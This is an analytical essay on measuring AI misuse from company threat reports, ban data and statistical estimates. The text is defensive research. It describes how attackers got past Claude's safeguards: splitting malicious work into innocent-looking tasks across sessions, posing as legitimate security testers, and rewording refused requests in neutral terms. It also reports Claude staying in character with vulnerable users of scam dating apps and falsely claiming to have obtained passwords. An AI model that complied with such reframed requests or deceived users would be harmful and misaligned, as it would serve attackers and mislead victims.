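Guru and colleagues support their view with changes in technique. Observations of account discovery, in which an intruder looks for valid user accounts, rose by 8.9%, and those of automated data theft rose by 6.2%. Capability development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. Better detection of attackers inside networks would produce the same pattern, so these changes are weaker evidence than they seem. Mishcon de Reya takes the fall in phishing as a sign that attackers have moved on to uses that matter more to their operations. That may be true, but attackers may also be using another company's model to write their phishing emails.

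The position of the boundary between low and medium risk also makes the rise look more dramatic. If the two halves had similar numbers of accounts, about 45% of all accounts were above the boundary. That puts it near the middle of the scores, where a modest increase in the typical score would push many accounts across. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, an average increase of about six points would be enough to produce the rise. Some of those points could come from the model, since the score includes its capacity to enable the harm. The same request to a more capable Claude could get a higher score, which would be a real increase in danger without any change in attackers' behaviour.

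Some of the rise is probably real. Google, which has different users and detectors, also saw attackers move towards automated operations in 2026. But the 1.7-fold increase is a poor measure of how much more dangerous attackers became. Anthropic could measure this better by running a single version of its classifiers over stored conversations from both halves of the year, then scoring the accounts by the same rules.

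### A score that depends on the detectors

Anthropic's safety classifiers help find the accounts and also contribute to their risk scores. Verizon lists the number of detection hits among the signals Anthropic uses to rate risk. An attacker who sets off many classifiers is therefore easier to catch and likely to get a higher score. A careful attacker is more likely to be missing from the data, and would tend to score lower if Anthropic found the account some other way. This can make dangerous attackers seem easier to detect than they are.

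It could also have contributed to the rise in riskier accounts. The calculation above assumed that each account's risk level was fixed and only the chance of recording the account changed. But if Anthropic added classifiers during the year, the same behaviour could produce more hits and more points, and move an account from low to medium risk. The share of riskier accounts would then go up even if Anthropic caught the same people.

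Guru and colleagues checked how much the scores depend on Claude's assessment of technical skill. When they removed it, the top six accounts stayed in the same order and the ranking of all 832 hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.96). They do not report a similar check for the classifier scores. Recalculating both halves of the year without them would show how much of the rise remained.

Anthropic has used the findings to update its classifiers to find the highest-risk attackers, and is extending them to techniques associated with high scores. This creates another feedback loop, because part of any increase in lateral movement in next year's study could come from the new classifiers. Anthropic could keep the results comparable across years by running the old classifiers alongside the new ones and recording which flagged each account.

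### Chained attacks have no category

The most dangerous attacker in the study did not stand out by number of techniques. This state-sponsored group ran the espionage campaign of November 2025, using Claude Code to carry out much of the hacking with little human help. It received the maximum risk score of 100, but it used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, much like dozens of medium-risk attackers, and several low-risk attackers used more than 30.

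A list of techniques does not show who or what decided on the next step. Suppose one attacker asks Claude for a scanning script, runs it, and comes back the next day for help stealing passwords and later for help moving to another machine. A second attacker gives an agent the name of a target and lets it do all three in an hour. Both would have the same techniques on record. Version 18 of ATT&CK had no number for autonomous chaining or for an AI's decisions about where to go next.

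All 13,873 observations matched an ATT&CK category, but this does not show that the catalogue covers AI misuse well, because a count of matched techniques cannot include behaviour that the catalogue leaves out. The espionage group did stand out on the risk score, probably because the score includes investigators' judgement of the harm and of the AI's part in it.

A red team that chose its tests from the technique counts would have the same gap. It might test scanning, password theft and lateral movement separately, and never check whether the model can link them without help. Anthropic says it is developing ways to detect multistep autonomous attacks, and it has discussed possible changes to ATT&CK with MITRE.

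The catalogue has changed twice since version 18. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April, version 19 split defence evasion, the largest tactic in Anthropic's data, into two new tactics called Stealth and Defense Impairment. It also merged Impair Defenses, which 54.9% of the accounts had used, into a technique with a new number, according to D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28*. Anyone who compares the 2025–26 counts with later ones will have to convert the categories first, or they may mistake the relabelling for a change in attackers' behaviour.

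Version 20 followed on 13 October. According to the October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026), it adds techniques that involve AI, along with an entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. The new categories can improve future counts, but to update the existing counts, Anthropic would have to reclassify the 832 accounts from its summaries.

### Comparing the accounts with actual breaches

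Verizon used Anthropic's data to look for signs that AI was changing real attacks. Its researchers had doubted in earlier years that the effect would be large enough to measure. They compared 837 observations of AI-assisted techniques for getting into a network with how intruders got in during actual breaches. Phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques and exploitation of software flaws 32%. In the breaches, phishing accounted for 16% and exploitation, the most common way in, for 31%.

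Phishing's share of breaches had barely changed over several years, so Verizon suggests that AI may not be making it more successful against organisations. AI may be helping criminals defraud individuals, whom the breach data do not cover. A red team would put phishing first if it relied on the misuse records, but exploitation first if it relied on the breach data. The comparison is rough, because the breach data end in October 2025 and the account data in February 2026, but it is a reason not to rank phishing by frequency alone.

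Verizon also checked whether attackers were using AI for unusual techniques by counting the known malicious programs and hacking tools in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue that use each technique. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none. Verizon concluded that AI was mainly helping attackers to automate and scale up familiar methods. It notes that "rare" here means uncommon within ATT&CK, since a completely new technique would not be in the catalogue. The result is good evidence that these attackers mostly asked for help with familiar techniques, but weak evidence on whether any of them invented something new.

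Verizon says of its own breach data that "it is clear that we conduct biased sampling." Publicly disclosed breaches are more likely to enter the data and classified ones less likely, and ransomware may be overrepresented because so many cases are available. Verizon gives a margin of error of 0.9 percentage points for breaches, but this covers only random variation.

In an appendix to Verizon's report, the risk expert Tony Martin-Vegue warns readers not to mistake its percentages for probabilities. Ransomware was present in 48% of the breaches, but this does not mean an organisation has a 48% chance of suffering a ransomware attack. Verizon counted a breach only if the attack succeeded, somebody noticed it, one of Verizon's contributors had access to the case, and the case met Verizon's quality criteria. Those criteria normally require at least seven recorded details, so Verizon, like Anthropic,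 excludes some poorly documented cases.

The two sources are still useful together because each covers cases the other misses. Verizon's breaches include those by attackers who used another company's model or no AI at all, while Anthropic's accounts include those of people whose attacks failed or never began. Neither source would include an attacker who runs an open-source model on their own computer and breaks into a company that never notices.

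## Published case reports and what they leave out

A red team outside the AI companies cannot see Google's 12,000 records or Anthropic's 832 accounts, so it has to rely on the cases that companies choose to publish. It can learn a lot from these reports about how attackers work, but very little about how common each kind of misuse is.

### Fifty-eight cases in three reports

The table counts the cases in OpenAI's October 2025 report and February 2026 update, and in Anthropic's September 2026 report. Covert influence means manipulating public debate while hiding who is behind it, often with fake accounts. Distillation here means a rival company secretly training its own model on Claude's answers.

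| Harm area | OpenAI, October 2025 | OpenAI, February 2026 | Anthropic, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Covert influence | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Scams | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Surveillance or targeting of individuals | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Conventional weapons | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Biology | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Distillation | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 7 | 7 | 44 |

A team that divided its time by these counts would set some strange priorities. It would spend three-sevenths of its time on hacking in October and none in February if it used OpenAI's reports, although Anthropic was banning hackers' accounts throughout those months. If it used Anthropic's reports, it would spend 2% of its time on scams and 16% on distillation, where the main victim is Anthropic itself.

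The cases also differ greatly in size. One of Anthropic's influence cases is a single account that wrote Kenyan political tweets in batches of 50. One distillation case is a campaign by Alibaba that used thousands of fraudulent accounts and more than 151 million exchanges with Claude. The only scam case is a network of over 20 dating apps, where more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. That is probably more people than many of the influence operations deceived, since most of the influence content Anthropic found drew little or no genuine engagement.

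Even if every case were the same size, the counts would not show how common each type of misuse is. Six published hacking cases could come from 60 real operations, if the company detected half of them and published a fifth of those, or from 6,000, if it detected 5% and published 2% of those. Adding another company's reports brings in two more unknown rates, and the same attacker may appear twice. For example, OpenAI reported on an actor and, a year later, linked it to an influence operation that Anthropic had exposed.

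To estimate the publication rate, an outsider would need to know how many cases the company investigated but did not publish. None of the three reports includes this figure for any harm area. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it for scams, but without either of the underlying numbers, this ratio does not show how many scams there are.

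Anthropic prefers to publish notable and novel cases, so the published cases can differ considerably from the misuse it detects. Lateral movement was rare among the 832 banned accounts, but at least two of the six published hacking cases describe it. An outside team relying on the published cases would therefore be more likely to notice lateral movement than an inside team that ranked techniques by frequency. The selection helps here because it favours serious attacks. But it also favours unusual ones, and a common fraud that costs many people a little money may never be novel enough to publish.

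Published cases probably overrepresent careless attackers too, since investigators can say more about people who give themselves away. In one of OpenAI's scam cases, a user asking for tax advice gave their occupation as "scammer". Iranian propagandists used VPNs to hide their location, but repeatedly named their institutions in conversations with Claude. Anthropic publishes some cases that it cannot attribute to an organisation, but investigators have much less to write about when an anonymous user reveals little about their purpose.

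Outside tips also affect which cases are selected. Anthropic found a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner, and the Kenyan account after a tip from OpenAI. Anthropic is likely to hear less about operations in places where nobody is investigating them.

### No published misuse of the strongest models

Anthropic says that only one of its misuse cases, a case of distillation, involved Claude Fable or Mythos-class models, its most capable. That case appears to be the one in which the Chinese company Zhipu tried to extract Fable's hacking skills. A red team might conclude that attackers are not using these models and that it should spend its time on other models.

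The statement is mostly about the cases in the report, so it does not rule out misuse that Anthropic found and left out. For hacking, Anthropic goes further and says it found no malicious activity on these models. There are at least four possible explanations, and more than one could be true:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | What else would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger safeguards | Zhipu gave up on Fable and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, because its staff thought their safeguards were weaker. | Logs show many blocked attempts on Fable, and skilled red teamers also fail. |
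| Limited access | Mythos is not open to the public. One criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach a pre-release Claude model, and all of them failed. | Logs show few malicious requests of any kind, and cases appear as more people get access. |
| Short exposure | The report covers December 2025 to August 2026, but Anthropic launched Fable for general use only in June. | Cases appear after a few more months, without any change in safeguards or detection. |
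| Missed detection | Some customers use Claude through services that keep no record of their conversations. Others use stolen access keys, so their activity appears under the owner's name. | Anthropic fails to notice simulated attacks, or investigators of a break-in find signs of Fable that Anthropic had missed. |

The absence of Fable cases proves little, as a rough calculation shows. Excluding distillation, Anthropic published 37 cases over nine months, or about four a month, all involving its other models. If Fable produced publishable cases at a tenth of that rate, it would produce 1.1 on average between its launch on June 9 and the end of August. Assuming cases arise independently and at a steady rate, the chance of none in that period would be 33%.

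Finding and investigating a case also takes time. If it takes Anthropic two months, the expected number of Fable cases falls to 0.3 and the chance of seeing none rises to 74%. If Fable had instead produced cases as fast as all the other models combined, the expected number without any delay would be about 11. The absence of cases is therefore good evidence against misuse on that scale, but weak evidence against a lower level.

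Fable's design could also affect the count. At launch, its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, so an attacker who started with Fable could appear in the records as a user of the weaker one.

For Mythos, limited access may be enough to explain the absence. For Fable, the Zhipu case is evidence that the safeguards work, but it concerns one attacker with one aim. An outside red team can test this explanation without seeing logs by trying methods on Fable that worked on older Claude models. Stronger safeguards become a more likely explanation if the methods fail, and if any succeed, the team has found a weakness it had no reason to expect from the published cases.

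### The espionage campaign of November 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic first reported on the state-sponsored espionage group that later received its maximum risk score. Anthropic said the group was Chinese and had attacked about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The group broke into a small number of them. It divided the attack into innocent-looking tasks and told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security firm. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people making only a few key decisions. Claude also made mistakes, sometimes claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work.

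According to Forrester's *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem*, some security practitioners saw such reports as a chance to learn, while others dismissed them as marketing. A common complaint about the November report was that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as network addresses and the digital fingerprints of malicious files, that defenders can search for in their own systems. Without these traces or the victims' names, outsiders could not check Anthropic's account or find out whether the same group had attacked them.

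Forrester agrees that the reports are marketing, but argues that cynicism about them is harmful because it leads security teams to ignore useful warnings. Only model providers can see this kind of activity, and critics were judging Anthropic's report by the standards of the world's best security companies. This is a good reason to read the report, but it does not answer the complaint, because outsiders have even more reason to want something they can check if only the provider can see the evidence.

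Indicators of compromise could have helped a victim confirm that a break-in took place, but that was only part of the dispute. A command looks much the same to the victim whether a person or a model chose it, so the indicators could not have shown whether Claude did 80% of the work or 30%. An independent reviewer would need the conversation logs to check that figure.

Anthropic has since published much more technical detail. Its September 2026 report includes indicators for many of the cases, such as the domains, a network address and the app packages used by the dating network. Outside reporting also supports some of the cases. Microsoft had already described the hotel Wi-Fi attacks that Anthropic attributes to a Russian espionage group. In 2023, the journalism network Forbidden Stories described a surveillance product much like the one that Anthropic found a commercial vendor building with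 Claude.

Anthropic also says that attackers of every type it investigated have since adopted the approach it described in November 2025. Google separately found an operation that needed no human during the intrusion, which makes the original account more believable but does not confirm the estimate that the model did 80–90% of the work. A red team does not need the exact percentage, since it can measure the model's share in its own tests.

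### Victims that security companies leave out

Security companies have published threat reports for much longer than AI companies have, so researchers have had more time to study what the security reports leave out. *A tale of two cybers* (Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, 2020) examined 700 public reports on targeted digital attacks from 2009 to 2018 to find out how often security companies reported attacks on civil society, such as activists, journalists and non-profit groups. Security companies published 629 of the reports, and independent research centres published the other 71.

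Only 82 of the 629 commercial reports (13%) discussed such attacks. They were the main focus of 22 reports and a secondary focus of 30, while the other 30 mentioned them in passing. Just eight reports tracked the use of commercial spyware against particular targets, and only two of those mentioned civil society. Meanwhile, Citizen Lab, a research centre at the University of Toronto, detected spyware infrastructure in 12 countries in 2012 and 51 in 2018.

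The 13% figure does not prove that companies under-report these attacks, because nobody knows the true share. Maschmeyer told Cybersecurity Dive that a more objective dataset for comparison does not exist. The study's evidence on particular hacking groups is more persuasive.

APT28 is a group linked to Russian military intelligence. In a phishing campaign that Citizen Lab tentatively linked to the group, civil society made up 21% of the targets, just behind governments at 24%. In another of the group's campaigns, the security firm SecureWorks put civil society's share at 36%. But of 57 commercial reports on APT28, only 15 mentioned civil society and only two made it a priority. A share of targets is not directly comparable with a share of reports, but a reader of most of these reports would not learn that activists and journalists were among the group's main targets.

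Maschmeyer and colleagues argue that companies favour cases with an unusual technique or a prominent victim or attacker. Public reports help sell private intelligence and protection services, which civil society groups usually cannot afford. Lenny Zeltser, chief security officer at Axonius, told Cybersecurity Dive that a good report brings in sales leads.

Another plausible explanation is that security companies may not detect attacks on groups that are not customers, because they see many attacks through their customers' systems. The study cannot fully separate this detection bias from selective publication, but in one case a company had a clue and did not discuss it. Trend Micro listed a web domain with "tibetnews" in its name among the traces of a hacking group, but its report named the group's targets as government, healthcare, transport and technology, and did not mention Tibetans.

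The reports also covered a skewed selection of attackers. When the companies named a government behind an attack on civil society, they named China, Russia or Iran 88% of the time. Most of the attacks that independent researchers attributed came from other governments, including those of Ethiopia and Mexico. These researchers have their own bias, since they look specifically for attacks on civil society, but their findings show that the companies' list was incomplete.

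More recent research suggests that reading several companies' reports helps. Suarez-Roman, Marciori and colleagues (2026), in *The CTI Echo Chamber*, used a language model to extract information from 13,308 files of threat reporting covering two decades. They measured the overlap between two publishers as what both covered divided by what either covered. The overlap averaged 23.4% among the 30 largest publishers and 1.3% across all publishers.

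For the 100 most frequently reported attackers, the best source typically contained less than 30% of the available information on motives, techniques and victims. Collecting nearly all of that information took more than 14 sources. The real overlap may be higher, because companies use different names for the same group and the researchers could not match all the names. The dataset also included only about 58% of the relevant reports that eight large publishers released in 2021. Still, a red team that reads only one company's reports will probably miss much of what others have published.

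### Which motives carry over to AI companies

AI companies also care about their reputations. Forrester says their reports are designed to show that they detected an attack, stopped it and added protections. They may leave out attacks they discovered only after a victim complained, because those would make them look worse.

Anthropic's published case reports include some failures. In one case, Claude refused to write a surveillance report for a Chinese user, who then reworded the request and got guidance that named ten citizens to target. In another case, a consultant used Claude to build a mass surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service. The platform ran on the service's own computers with a different model, so it could keep working after Anthropic banned the account.

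Companies also use the reports to influence policy. OpenAI's October 2025 report opens with the company's recommendations to the American government on making AI "democratic". Anthropic's biological cases support its argument for limiting the most powerful biology tools to approved users. Anthropic's seven distillation cases all concern Chinese competitors. The evidence may be sound, but a company has an extra reason to publish a case that supports its policy position or hurts a rival.

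This may be part of the reason China, Russia and Iran are so prominent in Anthropic's report. Excluding the biological cases, whose locations Anthropic withholds, 26 of the 39 cases involve people based in or working for those three countries. Another, simpler explanation is that Anthropic does not offer Claude there, so these users break its rules just by using it, and their attempts to hide their location can help investigators find them. The report also covers an influence operation by officials of the United Arab Emirates, an American partner, and others by companies in France and Turkey.

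AI companies' reports do not seem to share the neglect of civil society that Maschmeyer and colleagues found in security companies' reports. Security companies have a commercial reason to write about victims who can pay for protection. AI companies find misuse mainly through the attacker's account, so the victim does not have to be a customer. Ten of the 44 cases in Anthropic's report concern surveillance, and nearly all of those targeted dissidents, minorities or diaspora communities, but this is only one report.

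A security company may keep its best findings for paying subscribers, while an AI company has to consider whether a detailed account of how someone got past its safeguards would help the next attacker. Anthropic shared some evidence about the dating apps only with Apple and Google, which run the app stores. Outside red teams therefore often learn the general method an attacker used, but not the exact prompts that worked.

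### What an outside red team can use

A single well-documented case can justify a test, because it shows that someone tried a method and how the model responded. The team does not need to know how common the method is. Anthropic's report suggests several tests that a team might otherwise miss:

- An Iranian malware developer made ten openly malicious requests, and Claude refused nine. The safeguards were less consistent when the developer split the work into smaller tasks across later sessions. A red team could spread a whole project over several sessions instead of testing one prompt at a time.
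- In the dating apps, Claude's instructions looked like those for an ordinary companion chatbot. Some users told it that they were seriously ill or in distress. Claude's reasoning sometimes recognised the harm, but it stayed in character anyway. A team could check whether a model stops when a user is clearly vulnerable.
- The Russian operation in the Central African Republic used Claude to score radio staff partly on their political loyalty. When Claude pointed this out, the operator described the criteria in neutral terms and continued. A team could repeat a refused request with all the revealing words removed.

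The reports also cover activity that outsiders could rarely see before. Governments and United Nations panels have usually had to study weapons programmes through recovered hardware and public sources. Anthropic saw a group in Yemen return to Claude within hours of an apparently failed rocket test to find out what had gone wrong. The company can also catch an influence operation during planning, before social media companies have any posts to find.

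Forrester recommends using the reports to design red-team exercises, including tests of AI agents and of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. This is sensible, but to decide how much time each test deserves, the team needs other evidence, such as how much damage the attack could do and how well the current model performs it. Companies could help by publishing, for each harm area, how many cases they investigated and how many they left out of their reports. Outsiders still wouldn't know how much misuse the companies had missed, but they could at least measure how the choice of cases to publish changes the mix of harms reported.

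## Wald's bomber estimates and ways to count unseen misuse

AI companies do not know how much misuse they miss. The statistician Abraham Wald worked on a similar problem during the Second World War. He estimated how often enemy fire brought down American bombers, although he had damage records only for the planes that came back.

In the popular version of the story, officers want to armour the parts of the plane with the most bullet holes. Wald tells them to armour the parts with the fewest, because planes hit there did not return. The mathematician Bill Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found very little evidence for the best parts of this story. However, W. Allen Wallis, who worked in the same research group at Columbia University, later wrote that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits. *That Survivorship Bias Plane* (Liu, 2025) traces the famous picture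 of a plane covered in red dots to Cameron Moll, who drew it around 2005.

Wald's own account is a set of eight technical memoranda from about 1943, which the Center for Naval Analyses published in 1980 as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*. They are mostly equations and worked examples, with a brief remark that the results can guide where to put armour.

### The planes that did not return

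In Wald's first example, 400 bombers attack a target. Of these, 320 return without a hit, 60 return damaged and 20 do not return. The 60 damaged planes have 102 hits between them, none of them fatal, so an analyst who looked only at these planes would conclude that hits never bring a bomber down.

Let *q* be the chance that a plane survives a hit. If *q* is the same for every hit, the chance of surviving two is *q*², the chance of surviving three is *q*³, and so on. Wald imagined the enemy firing dummy bullets, which hit a plane without damaging it. Since 32 planes returned with one hit, about 32/*q* planes would have taken exactly one dummy bullet. Similarly, 20/*q*² would have taken two. All these planes together must add up to 80, because 320 of the 400 took no hits:

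32/*q* + 20/*q*² + 4/*q*³ + 2/*q*⁴ + 2/*q*⁵ = 80

The solution is about 0.851, so each hit has roughly a 15% chance of bringing the plane down. This also gives an estimate of what happened to the missing planes:

| Hits if the bullets were dummies | Planes that returned | Estimated total | Estimated losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 37.6 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 20 | 27.6 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 4 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
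| 5 | 2 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Total | 60 | 80 | 20 |

The method assumes that enemy fire caused every loss, so no plane ran out of fuel. It also assumes that the mission was representative, with no distortion from chance, and that earlier hits did not make a plane more vulnerable to later ones.

Wald also dropped the last assumption. If each hit can weaken the plane, the calculation gives a range instead of a single answer. The chance of surviving five hits is 45% under the original assumption, but without it could be as low as 9%. He then accounted for sampling error in a similar example with 500 planes. The 95% confidence limits for the probability of surviving one hit were 0.801 and 0.912, so the risk that a hit would bring down a plane could be anywhere from about 9% to 20%.

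### Why the number of holes is not enough

In another example, Wald estimated how vulnerable each part of the plane was. Of 400 planes, 359 returned, with 202 hits between them, and the overall chance of surviving a hit was 0.85.

| Part | Share of the plane's area | Hits on returning planes | Estimated chance of surviving a hit there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 26.9% | 39 | 61% |
| Fuselage | 34.6% | 78 | 95% |
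| Fuel system | 15.4% | 31 | 85% |
| Everything else | 23.1% | 54 | 98% |

For each part of the plane, Wald divided its share of the observed hits by its share of the area, then multiplied by 0.85. The engines made up 26.9% of the area but had only 19.3% of the observed hits, which suggests that many planes hit in the engines never came back.

The fuel system had the fewest holes, mainly because it was the smallest part. An officer who followed the popular moral and armoured the part with the fewest holes would have protected the fuel system, even though a hit to the engines was more than twice as likely to bring the plane down (39% versus 15%). The number of holes in a part is informative only when compared with the number it would have if hits there were harmless.

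The returning planes cannot supply that second number. If none of them has a hit in a certain area, either the enemy never hits that area or every hit there is fatal, and the damage records fit both explanations equally well. Wald's solution was to get the number from how the enemy's guns scatter their fire, or from shooting dummy bullets at a plane and recording where they land.

### A record of the attackers who got caught

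Wald had records of the bombers that returned, while an AI company mostly has records of the attackers it caught. A banned account is like a plane that was shot down, and the successful attackers are missing from the data. Ban data may therefore show what careless attackers do.

Suppose 100 careful attackers and 100 careless ones misuse a model. The company catches 10% of the careful attackers and 60% of the careless ones, so it bans 10 and 60 accounts. If 90% of the careful attackers and 20% of the careless ones split their work into innocent-looking pieces, then 55% of all attackers use this method, but only 30% of the banned ones do (21 of 70). A red team that relied on the bans would underestimate how common the method is because its users are hard to catch.

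The company also lacks a total that Wald's equation depended on. Wald knew that 400 planes had set out, so he knew that 20 were missing. The company knows how many accounts it has but not how many are misusing its model, so it cannot use his equation directly and needs another way to estimate the missing cases.

### Matching two companies' lists

Ecologists often estimate the size of an animal population by capture–recapture. They catch some animals, mark and release them, then check how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. Two AI companies could use their lists of malicious actors in the same way.

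Suppose company A identifies 120 actors in a year, company B identifies 80, and 12 are on both lists. Company A has found 12 of B's 80 actors, or 15%. If A has found 15% of all actors as well, there must be 800:

estimated total = (A's actors × B's actors) ÷ actors on both lists = (120 × 80) ÷ 12 = 800

The companies have found 188 different actors between them, so about 612 would be unknown to both. The estimate is imprecise because there are so few matches. Chance could easily have produced 8 matches, which would give a total of 1,200, or 16, which would give 600.

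A more serious problem is that the formula assumes the two lists are independent, meaning that being on one list makes an actor no more or less likely to be on the other. AI companies share tips, which makes the estimate too low. If A told B about 20 actors that B had missed, B's list would grow to 100 and the overlap to 32. The estimate would fall to 375, although the number of actors was the same. Careless actors also lower the estimate, because both companies are likely to catch them.

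Actors who specialise in one service push the estimate up. Suppose 600 actors use A's model and 400 use B's, but only 100 use both, for a true total of 900. If each company catches 20% of the actors on its own service, their lists will again have 120 and 80 names. But only about 4 names will be on both lists, so the formula will give 2,400.

Failed matches also push the estimate up, because a company may know an actor only by an email address and a payment card, and the same person can use different ones elsewhere. The estimate excludes actors whom neither company could catch, such as those who run open-source models on their own computers.

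Because these errors run in opposite directions, it is hard to treat the figure of 800 as either a minimum or a maximum. The companies could improve the estimate by removing actors that one company found through a tip from the other, and by making a separate estimate for actors known to use several services. A third company's list would help show whether the first two are dependent, but only if that company had detected the actors on it independently.

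Shared lists often do not meet that condition. In *Helping hands*, Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022) studied a volunteer group of more than 4,000 members that collected information on cyber threats during the COVID-19 pandemic. The group mostly aggregated what the security industry already had. If a third list is copied from the first two, its matches cannot be used to estimate how many attackers all three missed.

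### Two expensive feeds with little in common

OpenAI's and Anthropic's case reports mention some actors that another company also found, but neither developer appears to have published a count of the overlap. The closest measurements come from companies that sell threat intelligence, which includes lists of indicators of compromise (the technical traces that attackers leave) and reports on hacking groups.

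*A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared two leading threat intelligence vendors. Such services cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year, and researchers normally can't get access under their licences. One author got access by working as an intern at an organisation that subscribed to both. The two vendors had supplied 420,173 indicators with their reports from 2013 to 2018.

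The researchers looked at 22 hacking groups that both vendors claimed to track. On average, the vendors had only 2.5% to 4.0% of their indicators for these groups in common, depending on the type of indicator. When both listed the same indicator, the second vendor listed it about a month after the first on average. The researchers had deliberately made choices that would overstate the overlap, such as treating an indicator as valid for 360 days, while earlier work had used 30.

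LARGnet's blog post *The added value of threat intelligence* quotes the study's overall results for the two vendors' indicators. The second vendor had 13.0% of the first vendor's indicators, and the first had 1.3% of the second's. Under the capture–recapture assumptions, the two together would have found about 14% of all the indicators in their field. The real share is probably higher, because vendors see attacks partly through their own customers' networks, and if the two have different customers, they will have fewer matches than two independent samples would.

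One group of attackers can also use thousands of network addresses, so two vendors can both know the group well and still list different addresses as indicators. Similarly, if a fraud network has 50 accounts on each of two AI services, both companies may discover it without a single account in common. An estimate of how many attackers are missing therefore has to match groups or people. An estimate of missing accounts would be much larger and less useful for deciding what to test.

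The study is still a reason not to treat a well-funded company's records as nearly complete. It covers only two vendors, but earlier research supports this conclusion. Previous studies found that any two open feeds shared at most 10% of their entries, and *Reading the Tea leaves* (2019) found significant limitations across a broad range of public and commercial feeds.

Bouwman and colleagues also interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid services. They minded limited coverage less than information that wasted their analysts' time. This preference makes sense for a busy security team, but it gives vendors little reason to measure what they miss.

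### Planting test accounts

The closest equivalent to Wald's dummy bullets is a planted account, from which a red team runs unannounced simulated misuse:

estimated recording rate = planted accounts on record ÷ planted accounts used

Suppose the team runs 50 simulated intrusions and the company catches and properly documents 10. The recording rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence range of about 11% to 33%. If the company has 54 real accounts on record for the same behaviour, the best estimate of the true number of such accounts is 270 (54 ÷ 0.20), and the range is roughly 160 to 480. If the company catches none of the 50, its recording rate is probably below 6%, and the true number could be 900 or far more.

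The red team can also use the test's result immediately, because a method that gets through every time is worth fixing even if nobody knows how many attackers use it.

The main weakness is that the result applies only to the behaviour the team planted. A tester who asks directly for help with an intrusion may get caught 80% of the time, while one who splits the job across several weeks and accounts may get caught 5% of the time. The company could measure both rates, but to combine them into an overall rate, it would have to know how many real attackers use each approach, and its ban data cannot reliably provide that.

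Averages can hide large differences. In the last of his memoranda, Wald divided hits by part of the plane and type of ammunition. The average hit had a 7% chance of bringing the plane down, but a 20-millimetre cannon shell in the engine had a 53% chance. A company could break down its detection rates by harm and by method, although it would soon run short of data. Wald's estimate for cannon shells in the engine relied on just seven hits among the returning planes.

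Testers may also be easier or harder to catch than real attackers. They often know how the safeguards work, but their new accounts lack the history of a stolen or long-established one. The results will go out of date as attackers learn from bans.

### Reading a random sample

A random sample can reveal misuse that no tester thought to plant. Reviewers examine randomly chosen conversations, whether or not a classifier flagged them, and use the proportion that are malicious to estimate the proportion in all traffic.

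The difficulty is that serious misuse is rare. For a 95% chance of finding at least one case, the company needs a sample of about

3 ÷ share of conversations that are malicious

If one conversation in 100,000 is malicious, the company would need to review 300,000 conversations to be fairly sure of finding one. At 200 a day, this would take one reviewer 1,500 working days. A single case would still leave the true rate very uncertain. Estimating it to within about 20% would take around 100 cases, which means reviewing about 10 million conversations.

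A model could do the first reading, but it will make mistakes. If it wrongly flags one honest conversation in 1,000, a sample of 300,000 will produce about 300 false alarms and perhaps three real cases. People could check all 303 flagged conversations, but they would not see any case the model had missed, so the audit would have the same detection problem as the company's usual classifiers.

The company can reduce the work by sampling more heavily where it expects misuse. Suppose 80% of malicious conversations are coding sessions that use network tools, which make up 1% of traffic. One in 1,250 of these sessions will be malicious, so a sample of 3,750 would probably contain a case. To avoid biasing the overall estimate, the company has to weight each case by how heavily it sampled that type of conversation. If it reviews one in 100 of these sessions, it should count each case it finds as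 100. Analysts of patrol records have to make a similar correction for where patrols went.

The company still has to sample the other 99% of traffic, since that is where unexpected misuse would be. Only about one in 495,000 of those conversations is malicious in this example. If the company reviews one in 10,000, each malicious conversation it finds would add 10,000 cases to its estimate, and most samples of a practical size would contain none. The heavier sampling makes the estimate much better for misuse the company already expected, but does little to improve it for unexpected misuse.

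An audit that finds nothing can still be useful. If careful reviewers find no malicious conversations in a random sample of 300,000, the company can be fairly confident that the rate is below one in 100,000. This depends on the reviewers recognising misuse, which is difficult when they see only one conversation from a longer project. Sampling whole accounts would be better, but it takes longer and exposes more of each customer's private work. No audit can cover conversations that the company does not store.

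### Grouping conversations without a list of harms

Anthropic's Clio, introduced in December 2024, looks for patterns in conversations without a preset list of what to find. Claude first summarises each conversation, leaving out personal details. Software then converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that conversations about similar things have similar numbers, and groups those with similar numbers together. Claude names and describes each group and arranges the groups into broader categories. Analysts can look through these categories without reading the conversations.

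Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. The individual conversations did not break Anthropic's rules, but many accounts used prompts with a similar structure. A classifier trained to judge single conversations would have had trouble finding this network, and a tester would have had to think of this kind of abuse before testing for it.

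Clio is much less suited to rare misuse. If one conversation in 100,000 is malicious, a million conversations would contain only ten malicious ones, and Clio withholds very small groups to protect users' privacy. An attacker who disguises an intrusion as system administration will probably end up in a large group with honest administrators. Claude also writes the summaries, so a cover story that fooled it during the conversation may fool it again.

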